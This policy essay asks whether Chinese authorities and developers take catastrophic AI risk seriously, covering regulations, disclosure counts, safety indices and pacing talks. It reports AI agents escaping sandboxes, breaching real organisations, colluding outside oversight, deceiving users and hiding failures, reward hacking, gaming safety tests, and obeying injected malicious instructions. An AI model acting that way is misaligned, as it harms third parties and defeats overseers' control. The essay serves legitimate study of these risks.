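In May the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to Reuters, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The phrase covers more than catastrophic loss of control, since it also applies to an agent that deletes a customer's files. Still, a developer would need the same abilities to stop a more dangerous system.

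Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, addressed frontier safety more directly on September 1. Outlook India reports that she called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments), get around safety limits and attack real production systems. The problem was no longer limited to American models, since researchers had reported in August that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute.

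China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which may be the most important development. Brian Tse says it would be the first in the world. It would also have more legal force than the existing chatbot standard, which is formally only a recommendation.

Its value for frontier safety will depend on what an agent has to do to pass. A 90-page report that TC260 published earlier in 2026 suggests a fairly practical focus. According to AI Safety in China, the report identifies 11 threats and deals mostly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Those measures could form the basis of a serious test for loss of control, but a developer might also be able to meet them with a shutdown mechanism that has not been tested on an uncooperative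 model.

On March 20, TC260 also set up an AI safety working group, WG9, to write such standards. It takes over work previously done mainly by a group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. Its four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, a state centre for information-security evaluation and CAICT.

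At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260's priorities for 2026, published four days later, were less ambitious. They included agent safety and guardrails, alongside humanlike services, personal data and ways of grading AI applications. Guardrails could cover weapons advice, but the priorities did not single out weapons or deception.

### What senior officials say

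Xi Jinping personally backed AI safety in July 2026, in his first keynote speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to pay close attention to its "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks. Both are also among TC260's main risk categories, so the committee's work seems somewhat connected to what Xi says.

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, Asia Society, 2026), Paul Triolo, who attended the conference, calls Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking". He quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that the comments "could have been written by me". But the specific promises reported from the speech, 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and new centres for international cooperation, would not put more staff into testing frontier models.

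*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that Xi, in Washington in September, repeated his point about human control. The foreign ministry had used similar language that month, when its spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control" (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). Speeches to foreign audiences commit a government to little, but a leader's words also have consequences inside the Chinese system, where officials who want money or staff for AI safety can now quote Xi.

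According to Reuters, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on September 13 that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security.

A cyberattack on power grids or hospitals could be catastrophic, so Chen's article is evidence against the idea that Chinese authorities disregard catastrophic risk. It is weaker evidence that they would restrain their own developers. A minister who fears American models may want better defences, tighter control of foreign software and stronger Chinese models, and only the last directly concerns the pace of Chinese AI development. Bessent reasons similarly about Chinese models.

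### Evidence that catastrophe ranks lower

A 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, accepts that artificial general intelligence could bring a risk of loss of control but ranks that risk as a medium-to-low priority for governance, on the grounds that it is unlikely in the near term. According to ChinAI, its four authors were affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. The report is therefore better evidence of official thinking than one professor's opinion, though it was not a government decision.

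The ranking also predates the incidents of 2026. If loss of control ranked low because it seemed unlikely, reports of models attacking real systems were a good reason to reconsider. Framework 3.0 suggests that some officials did reconsider, but it includes no new ranking to compare with the old one.

CAICT's own tests varied in scope. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The results it published for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In February 2026 it released a much broader benchmark, with tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But it announced only some of the benchmark's categories for testing in the first half of the year, and it was unclear when it would test the rest.

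Alvin Graylin, Triolo's co-author, left the same Shanghai conference with a much less favourable impression. His contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and concludes that Chinese authorities still care mainly about whether AI output follows state content rules. Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress in Beijing, and thinks joint work against criminals and terrorists is more likely to succeed.

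Triolo and Graylin partly describe different people. Triolo writes about researchers and institutions that specialise in safety, while Graylin writes about the regulators who decide what companies must do. Graylin relies on unnamed contacts, so outsiders can't check how representative they were, and he wrote before Wang Lihong's warning and Framework 3.0. Even so, his account fits the binding rules better than Triolo's.

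The institutions have a similar weakness. CnAISDA is a network, and it began without its own staff, budget or testing role. Triolo argues that foreigners were wrong to look for a single institute, because Beijing prefers to divide the work among several bodies. That is a reasonable defence, since a network can still test models if one of its members has the skill and the authority.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skill to test AI models, and it runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. However, Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal power to demand access to an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. Because the laboratory also builds its own models, competitors might reasonably object to giving it their secrets.

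### Duties, staff and money

| Measure | Connection with catastrophic risk | Practical force |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Covers deception, escape from tests, self-improvement and loss of control | Guidance that regulators may use as a benchmark |
| May 2026 policy on agents | Names "operational loss of control" | Joint policy of three government bodies; sets general aims for developers |
| Agent-safety standard | Depends on the final text | Mandatory if adopted |
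| TC260 working group | Chair wants early work on frontier risks; most priorities for 2026 are more immediate | Drafts standards |
| CAICT's 2026 benchmark | Includes deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse | Only some categories scheduled for the first half of 2026 |
| CnAISDA | Discusses frontier safety with foreign institutes | No domestic testing role of its own |

The table is enough to reject the claim that Chinese authorities ignore catastrophic risks entirely. Several Chinese bodies have described these risks in detail, and at least two are working on standards or tests that could address them. It would be much easier to defend the claim that Chinese authorities give these risks less weight than political control or economic growth.

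Most of the measures are advisory, which matters because earlier advice on frontier risk did not become a requirement. A Carnegie Endowment article suggested that version 2.0 of the framework could preview future technical standards and perhaps regulations, but what happened after version 1.0 is a reason not to assume so. TC260 wrote about loss of control in 2024, but AI Safety in China found that the country's first national AI security standards, completed the following year, concentrated on current harms.

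The same could happen again, although there are now more ways it might not. Besides the agent standard, two groups of Chinese legal scholars have proposed that a future AI law include duties concerning extreme risks. One group, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants developers of foundation models to monitor and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control or cascading failures. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, said in August that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, but that does not commit the government to adopting the scholars' proposals.

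Spending is harder to judge because ministries and state laboratories do safety work within much larger budgets. CnAISDA's lack of a separate budget therefore doesn't mean that the state spends nothing, though it does make the network's work hard to distinguish from what its members would have done anyway. A permanent team with its own funding, computing power and published test results would be better evidence that safety is a priority than another association or yearly framework.

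Binding duties would be even stronger evidence, provided they included tests for specific dangers. A standard for AI agents could require developers to show that their systems stop when told to, even when stopping means failing at the task. A rule on powerful models could require developers to test whether a model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and could give an outside body access to models that companies keep for internal use. Regulators would also have to enforce these requirements against important companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

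Enforcement would show how officials choose when safety conflicts with their other goals. Beijing has already put controlling content ahead of releasing AI quickly. In 2023 Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, even though the country was eager to catch up with ChatGPT. If the CAC similarly delayed a leading Chinese model because the model had helped testers design a pathogen or had broken out of its sandbox, that would be better evidence of official priorities than speeches about human control.

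## What Chinese developers test, publish and safeguard

Chinese law does not require developers to test whether a model can help build weapons or escape its operators' control, so companies decide whether to run such tests. The developer version of the claim is that they do little of this testing. Outsiders can check this by looking for results the companies have published or by testing the models themselves.

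### A count of 857 releases

The largest count of published safety results appeared in October 2026. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and StepFun, released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, it found a published safety result for 31 of the models, or 3.6 percent. Nine models (1.1 percent) had a result available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

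That leaves 13 releases in neither group, probably because of how SemiAnalysis defined a disclosure. It counted only specific results for a named model, on topics such as harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities or resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards). The 13 releases may have come with a general statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety, or with a result for a related model, neither of which counted.

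Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes the method in more detail. The 857 releases consisted of 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis recorded when each one was released, under what licence, and whether its weights were available. It then searched model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model), launch notes and technical reports. If a company published a result for its main model, the researchers did not count it for other sizes and versions.

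This last rule lowers the percentage. If a company released a model in eight sizes and published thorough tests of only the largest, SemiAnalysis would record one release with a result and seven without, although some of the seven might be too weak to endanger anyone. Companies also name sizes and versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank the companies by safety.

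The definition is less strict about what the tests cover. A score for toxic language counts as much as a test of whether a model could help someone make a virus, so some of the 31 results may concern only content safety. SemiAnalysis separately said that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for dangerous capabilities that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This is better evidence for the developer version than the 3.6 percent, because it doesn't depend on how many small models a company releases.

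Neither finding shows that the companies ran no tests. A public DeepSeek document, for example, describes safety evaluations, attacks on the company's own models and internal systems for managing risk. The description would not count as a result, and outsiders cannot check it, but the tests may well have taken place.

SemiAnalysis did not publish a comparable count for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have issued safety reports or model cards for some major launches, so they would almost certainly do better on frontier models, but the share of all their releases with such documents is unknown. A fair count would have to include their minor versions and research models, as well as American companies that publish less.

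### Counting companies instead of models

*State of AI Safety in China*, the 2025 report by Brian Tse's consultancy Concordia AI, covered 13 leading developers from May 2024 to June 2025. According to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, nine of the 13 had published technical reports, but only three had included specific safety results. None had published results on loss of control or on misuse for chemical or biological weapons.

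For the following year, June 2025 to May 2026, Concordia found published results from five of ten leading companies, which raised the share from 23 to 50 percent. Part of this increase could come from the shorter list, since removing companies that publish nothing raises the share by itself, but the number of companies publishing results also rose, from three to five.

Both Concordia's 50 percent and SemiAnalysis's 3.6 percent can be right. Concordia includes a company in its figure once the company publishes a single result, even if it releases 40 other models without one. A supporter of Chinese developers can quote the first figure and a critic the second, but neither figure shows whether a company has tested its most capable model for the most serious dangers.

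Alex Colville has pointed out that Concordia has some interest in showing that Chinese safety work deserves foreign attention. That makes its unflattering findings more persuasive. Its 2025 report found no published results on the two kinds of risk most relevant to the developer version of the claim, more than a year before SemiAnalysis reached the same conclusion.

According to the same report, the growth Tse described in Chinese frontier-safety papers was from an average of 11 a month to 26. Some were about detecting deception by AI systems. The count includes papers from universities and state laboratories as well as companies, so it is better evidence of expertise in the country than of what Alibaba or DeepSeek does before a launch.

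### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares Chinese and American companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, outside benchmarks, news reports and a survey of the companies. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts then graded the companies against absolute standards rather than against each other. The overall grade is an average of the six domain grades.

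| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
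| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- |
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D- | D- | F |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, received the lowest score. Three American companies were well ahead of all the Chinese ones, and Meta was somewhat ahead. But Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Elon Musk's xAI, so the index doesn't support a simple ranking by country. The institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one".

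The domain grades are more useful than the averages. The "current harms" grade depends largely on how models perform on safety benchmarks and how well their safeguards resist attack. Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta and xAI. All three Chinese companies failed "risk assessment", where the panel considered whether companies test their flagship models for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders do so before release.

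The index and SemiAnalysis therefore both show the widest gap in dangerous-capability testing. The best Chinese models behave more like American ones on ordinary safety benchmarks than their developers' records on such testing would suggest.

The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions, and Z.ai with having some means of responding to incidents and reducing threats from models used inside the company. But neither company had published a full safety framework, a document setting out how a developer will identify and control severe risks. According to the institute, the two companies' ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety. It said that a company that left everything to the government when it came to highly advanced AI would be showing "complete passivity".

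Regulation also helped Chinese companies in the previous edition, published in December 2025. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that reviewers commended China's mandatory content labels and incident reporting, which gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline than Western ones on some indicators. Between the two editions, DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-, while Alibaba stayed at D-.

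Like the SemiAnalysis count, the index has the weakness of relying mainly on what companies disclose. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one. Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did xAI or Mistral.

Some indicators may also favour Western companies. One gives credit for reporting to a scheme run by the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that excludes China, and another for signing the European Union's code of practice. The institute tried to limit this bias by briefing its seven reviewers on Chinese regulation. One of the reviewers was Zeng Yi, who also spoke on Bernie Sanders's panel. These two indicators are not enough to explain the failing grades on dangerous-capability testing.

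### Promises and published frameworks

In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, signed a safety pledge organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. According to ZDNet Korea, they promised to create dedicated safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and strengthen data security.

A company could do all of this without publishing anything, so it is hard to know how many of the 17 kept their word. Concordia found three companies with published results, but it covered only the first six months after the signing, a short time to build a testing programme. AI Frontiers noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from a second round of commitments.

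The commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are easier to check. Z.ai was among the companies from several countries that pledged to develop safety frameworks for severe risks. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said at the summit that safety might not be the most urgent problem but was extremely important and needed early preparation.

AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments by October 2025, and called compliance patchy worldwide. In mid-2026, two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute still found no full framework from Z.ai.

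Chinese companies have had a domestic example to follow since July 2025, so the lack of one can't have been the obstacle for long. That month, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* and results from frontier evaluations. The framework sets out a detailed process for monitoring and managing severe risks, which a company could adapt. The laboratory is not one of the nine leading developers, but its work shows that the necessary skills exist in China.

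The leading American companies did publish frameworks, but then loosened them. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reviewers complained that the companies were changing their own standards.

A framework offers limited protection if the company can rewrite it at will. But critics could identify the changes only because the companies had put their earlier pledges in writing. DeepSeek has published no framework, so critics cannot track changes to one.

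### What outsiders find when they test the models

Outsiders can test a model even if its developer publishes no results, at least when the public can use or download it. The results of these tests vary a great deal within China.

TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells tools for overseeing AI systems. The tests date from about November 2025. They measured how often models withstood prompts designed to bypass their safeguards:

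| Model | Developer | Share of jailbreak prompts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 97% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct | Alibaba | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 32% |

MiniMax did as well as Anthropic, while one of Alibaba's two models resisted less than half as many prompts as the other. An average for "Chinese models" would hide both facts. The differences between models matter more than the exact scores, because developers have since replaced most of these models and a seller of oversight tools benefits when customers worry about safeguards.

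A model with a fairly high score can still fail under repeated attempts. If each attempt had a separate 13 percent chance of success, as DeepSeek's score would imply, someone who tried ten times would have about a 75 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-4.5's 3 percent, the chance would be about 26 percent. Real attempts are not independent, and a company that monitors its users can close an account after the first few, but it cannot cut off someone running a downloaded copy.

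In Colville's informal test, DeepSeek and Alibaba models gave dangerous instructions in response to an old trick. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse. Both results fit the lower half of the table, and the think tank has little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models.

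In the best-known American government result, which CNAS cites, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. As in the Chinese warnings about OpenClaw, an attacker can hide such instructions in material that the agent reads, and an agent that obeys could leak its own user's passwords. This danger is different from a user asking for a weapons recipe.

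A ratio of 12 could mean a rise from 1 percent to 12 percent or from 5 percent to 60 percent, so it does not show how often the agents obeyed. Those rates would pose very different risks to a business using the agent. The figure is also from 2025 and covers one developer, so it can't describe Chinese models in general or DeepSeek's later V4 models.

CAISI has an interest in the comparison because its department promotes American technology and administers the controls on chip exports to China. That is a reason for other testers to repeat the work, though not evidence that the result is wrong. They can repeat it because DeepSeek releases its weights.

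Concordia AI also tests models, through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on July 19. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

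These findings are compatible because a model's risk depends on both what it can do and what it refuses. If a developer halves the number of harmful requests its model answers, but the remaining answers become much more useful to an attacker, the overall danger still grows. The timing calls for some caution about the size of the August increase, since a new version of the platform could also have changed the scores.

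Good results would support Concordia's argument that China takes safety seriously, but as a safety consultancy it also gains when clients think the risks are growing. It has reported stagnation and rising risk, so it at least does not use the platform only to advertise Chinese progress.

China's official tester depends more on the companies' cooperation. In 2026 the state think tank CAICT invited developers to register their models for assessment in June and July. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. Registration was voluntary, so a company that expected to do badly could stay away, which limits what the results can show about the whole industry.

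Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which is a newer difficulty for all these testers. The South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reports research by a laboratory in Singapore, which found that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave worse with a real user, so a good score is becoming weaker evidence of safety in both countries.

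In August, Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. In October, Reuters reported tests in which Chinese agents deceived users and concealed their failures. Although this behaviour occurred in tests, it shows that the loss-of-control problem isn't confined to American models.

### New safeguards in 2026

Several Chinese companies acted more visibly on frontier risks in 2026, starting with Z.ai. In mid-August, the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026) credited Z.ai with two of the most significant frontier-safety moves by any Chinese developer, both made in little more than a month. In September, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages.

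In a staged release, a developer offers a model to some users, or through some forms of access, before others. This gives the company and outside testers time to find faults while fewer people can exploit them. This is especially valuable for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall once people have downloaded it. A staged release only works as a safety measure if the company is prepared to stop the release between stages.

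Concordia reported at the end of October that Moonshot had limited Kimi's use for offensive cyber operations. The report came about two months after news of Kimi K3's escape from the British sandbox, a related weakness exposed by outsiders. The timing doesn't prove that the escape led to the limits. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so limits on Moonshot's own service would not bind people who run the model elsewhere.

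Concordia reported in mid-October that ByteDance had set up a safety department. A department is better evidence of commitment than a signed pledge because it needs staff and a budget. Its importance will depend on whether it can delay a profitable product. The Future of Life Institute raises the same question about Google DeepMind, where it is unclear which internal body could halt a model's deployment independently of senior executives.

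DeepSeek has worked on reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Colville explains the problem with an experiment that OpenAI researchers described in 2016. They trained an agent to play a boat-racing game and used points to measure its performance. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets, which earned more points than finishing the race.

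Reward hacking can do much more damage when an agent has access to a computer network. According to Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, OpenAI identified it as a primary driver of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A method that prevents agents from cheating could therefore help prevent loss of control, even if DeepSeek developed it because customers don't want a coding agent that passes its tests by tampering with them.

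Alibaba's Qwen team also addressed the problem in a June paper on how to reward coding agents. The team concluded that reward hacking "is not a bug that can be patched" and would follow from any sustained training towards an imperfect goal, including the company's own training.

Colville also examined Chinese laboratories' technical papers for accounts of incidents during training and testing. He found descriptions of agents that exploited network access their sandboxes already allowed, and in some cases crashed internal infrastructure. None of the papers disclosed an agent breaking through a properly secured sandbox or attacking another organisation's systems.

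These examples refute the strict developer version of the claim, that Chinese companies do no frontier-safety work. They are much weaker evidence that the companies do enough. Most date from the second half of 2026, they come from a few companies, and outsiders have yet to show how well the new safeguards work. SemiAnalysis finished its count in mid-September, so it would have missed any results that ByteDance or Moonshot published with their latest changes.

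### American disclosure and American break-ins

Publishing safety results is not a reliable sign of safe conduct. The American companies at the top of the AI Safety Index had the most serious incidents known to the public in 2026.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, during a test of their skill at cyberattacks. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) shows that OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated the agents' behaviour. In August 2026 it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they were not meant to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

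Anthropic had failures of its own. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three models, including Mythos 5, broke into real organisations during evaluations that staff had set up incorrectly. The incidents went back to April, but the company did not disclose them until the end of July. In September, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express.

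The Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins both happened during tests of the models' cyber abilities. Critics accuse Chinese companies of neglecting such tests, which can themselves be dangerous because the tester deliberately encourages the model to attack something. A company that never ran them would avoid this kind of accident but would know less about what its model could do to its customers. Testing therefore needs secure isolation, which the AI Safety Index can't easily measure because companies seldom publish details of their security.

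Judged against an absolute standard, the incidents weaken any claim that American practice is safe. They are less useful as evidence against a gap in safety between American and Chinese companies, because known incidents in both countries depend on what companies reveal. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their failures even though, as Colville points out, no comprehensive federal law guarantees public disclosure. OpenAI would have found it difficult to stay silent for long, however, because Hugging Face had noticed the attack and said so before OpenAI identified the attackers.

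The apparent lack of similar break-ins by Chinese agents is therefore hard to interpret. Chinese agents may have attacked no one, they may be less capable of such attacks, their developers may run fewer cyber tests, or incidents may not have been made public. Only the first explanation would reflect well on the companies, and a weaker model's clean record would give little assurance about its successor.

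Strong safeguards also made American models less useful for analysing the intrusion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai with looser restrictions. Investigators have to examine malicious code, and a model trained to refuse anything that looks like hacking may refuse their requests too. A test that only counts refusals would give the American models higher scores without measuring this problem.

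Publishing results is still useful because it lets customers compare models, gives other researchers tests to repeat, and makes it harder for a company to abandon a safeguard unnoticed. But a count of publications measures how much outsiders can check, which is related to, but not the same as, how safely a company behaves. A company that published alarming results and released the model anyway would score higher than one that tested carefully in private and cancelled a dangerous model.

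Chinese companies do not fully control what they disclose. Z.ai built a public list of the software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and said it included only those already public. The list later disappeared from the company's website, where Z.ai now says that future findings will be released through state vulnerability databases. Rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. If a Chinese AI agent broke into another company's systems, officials in Beijing might know about it well before anyone who had downloaded the model.

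## Whether China would keep going if the United States slowed down

The case against a pause depends most on the claim that China would keep going at full speed if the United States slowed down. Nobody has observed whether it would, because the United States has not slowed down. But the Chinese government responded publicly to Amodei's September 2026 call for pacing, and Trump and Xi discussed AI in person later that month and again in November.

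### Beijing's answers to the pacing proposal

Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, gave two answers on consecutive days. On September 14, two days after Amodei published his essay, Guo said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only get in the way of sound global governance of AI. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, presents the remark as criticism of Amodei's view that democracies should slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

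The next day, reporters asked Guo about American researchers' warnings, and he called for safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". According to ETV Bharat, he also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own and that the United Nations should play the main role.

The two answers are compatible. Guo rejected an American company's plan on the Monday and accepted on the Tuesday that the danger that prompted it was real. He did not offer to slow Chinese development on either day, but he did not rule it out. His preference for the United Nations is hard to interpret. China has long wanted AI governance to go through the UN, where it has more influence than in groups of rich democracies. But negotiations there are slow, so a government that wanted to avoid limits could also safely recommend the UN.

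State media were harsher. Chen quoted Xin Qiang, a scholar of American affairs at Fudan University, as saying that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Two days later Qi reported the accusation that pacing was a way to contain China. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, predicted that no American company would really slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

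None of the experts in the two articles discusses whether China should slow down too. Editors at a state newspaper chose those experts, so the omission is stronger evidence about the editors than about Chinese opinion in general. The scepticism that Sheehan and Zhuang found among Chinese specialists leaves more room for persuasion than the official response did.

### Refusing to slow down and refusing to stay behind

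From Beijing's perspective, Amodei's plan would keep American companies ahead while Washington tried to increase their lead through tighter chip controls. Even a Chinese official terrified of losing control of AI would have good reason to refuse those terms. The refusal therefore shows that China objects to a slowdown designed to keep it behind, but very little about how it would respond to equal limits.

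Nuclear arms control offers a comparison. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed in a joint declaration to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) adds that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. The objection to pacing is similar, because China is willing to discuss the danger but doesn't want a limit that would keep it behind.

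This makes the objection look more sincere, since China applies it to weapons it plainly considers dangerous. It also makes a mutual pause harder to arrange. If both countries stopped on the same day, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted. China might prefer a common ceiling, which would let both countries develop AI up to an agreed level of capability but no further, so China could catch up while the United States waited. Many of the Americans who worry about losing the lead would reject a ceiling for that reason.

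### Reasons to expect China to keep going

Kyle Chan says Chinese policymakers think runaway AI is a long way off, which is the simplest reason to expect no slowdown from China. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, he also calls a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

China's position in the race gives it another reason to keep going. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. A country might be more willing to accept a pause if it were hopelessly behind or safely ahead. Chinese readers are hearing that the gap has almost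 closed. Qi cites a Stanford report that put the difference in overall performance between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. The figure is disputable, but people who believe it would think this a bad time to stop.

The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* connects Chinese optimism about AI with the "Century of Humiliation", the period from the Opium Wars to 1949 when foreign powers repeatedly defeated and exploited China. In this account, ordinary Chinese people remember that their country industrialised too slowly, and they see the founders of companies such as Huawei and DeepSeek as defenders of national pride. A Chinese leader who agreed to slow down at America's request would have to explain the decision to that public. Xi could probably do so because he controls the media, but he would need to show that China got something in return.

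A rough calculation shows how China's choice could depend on both the danger it perceives and the terms of a deal. Suppose American companies have already slowed down, and Beijing values the lead it could gain by racing at 10 points and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 100. Racing is then worth 10 points minus 100 times the extra risk of catastrophe it creates, while matching the slowdown is worth zero. Beijing should match if it thinks the extra risk is above 10 percent and race if it thinks the risk is lower. If matching would also keep China in second place, and Beijing counts that as a loss of 5, the threshold rises to 15 percent.

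These numbers are invented, and governments do not decide this way, but the calculation shows why a fair offer might still fail. Better terms would lower the threshold from 15 to 10 percent, which would make no difference to an official who puts the risk at 1 percent. Only evidence of danger could persuade that official, so the incidents of 2026 may matter more than any American proposal. The same applies to Trump, who puts the risk close to zero.

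The speed of Chinese developers also depends on more than Beijing's willingness to race. Greg Casar argued that they would have fewer American models to copy during a pause. Bessent, who thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 processors that Nvidia is allowed to sell them, because China is trying to build its own. If both men are right, China could refuse to reciprocate and still slow down somewhat. That would weaken the reciprocity version of the claim, though American policymakers would learn nothing from it about Chinese intentions.

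### Reasons to expect some restraint

The Communist Party has its own reasons to hold back technology it can't supervise, as it did with chatbots in 2023. Its security minister fears cyberattacks from American models, but an AI agent made in China could do just as much damage to the country's power grid. These worries could lead Beijing to restrict agents or delay a particular model whatever Washington did.

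Official priorities also change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing shifts between control and growth depending on how it sees its own technological and economic position. If officials favour growth when they feel behind, they are least likely to accept limits now. They might become more willing as China catches up, but by then the United States would have a smaller lead to give up.

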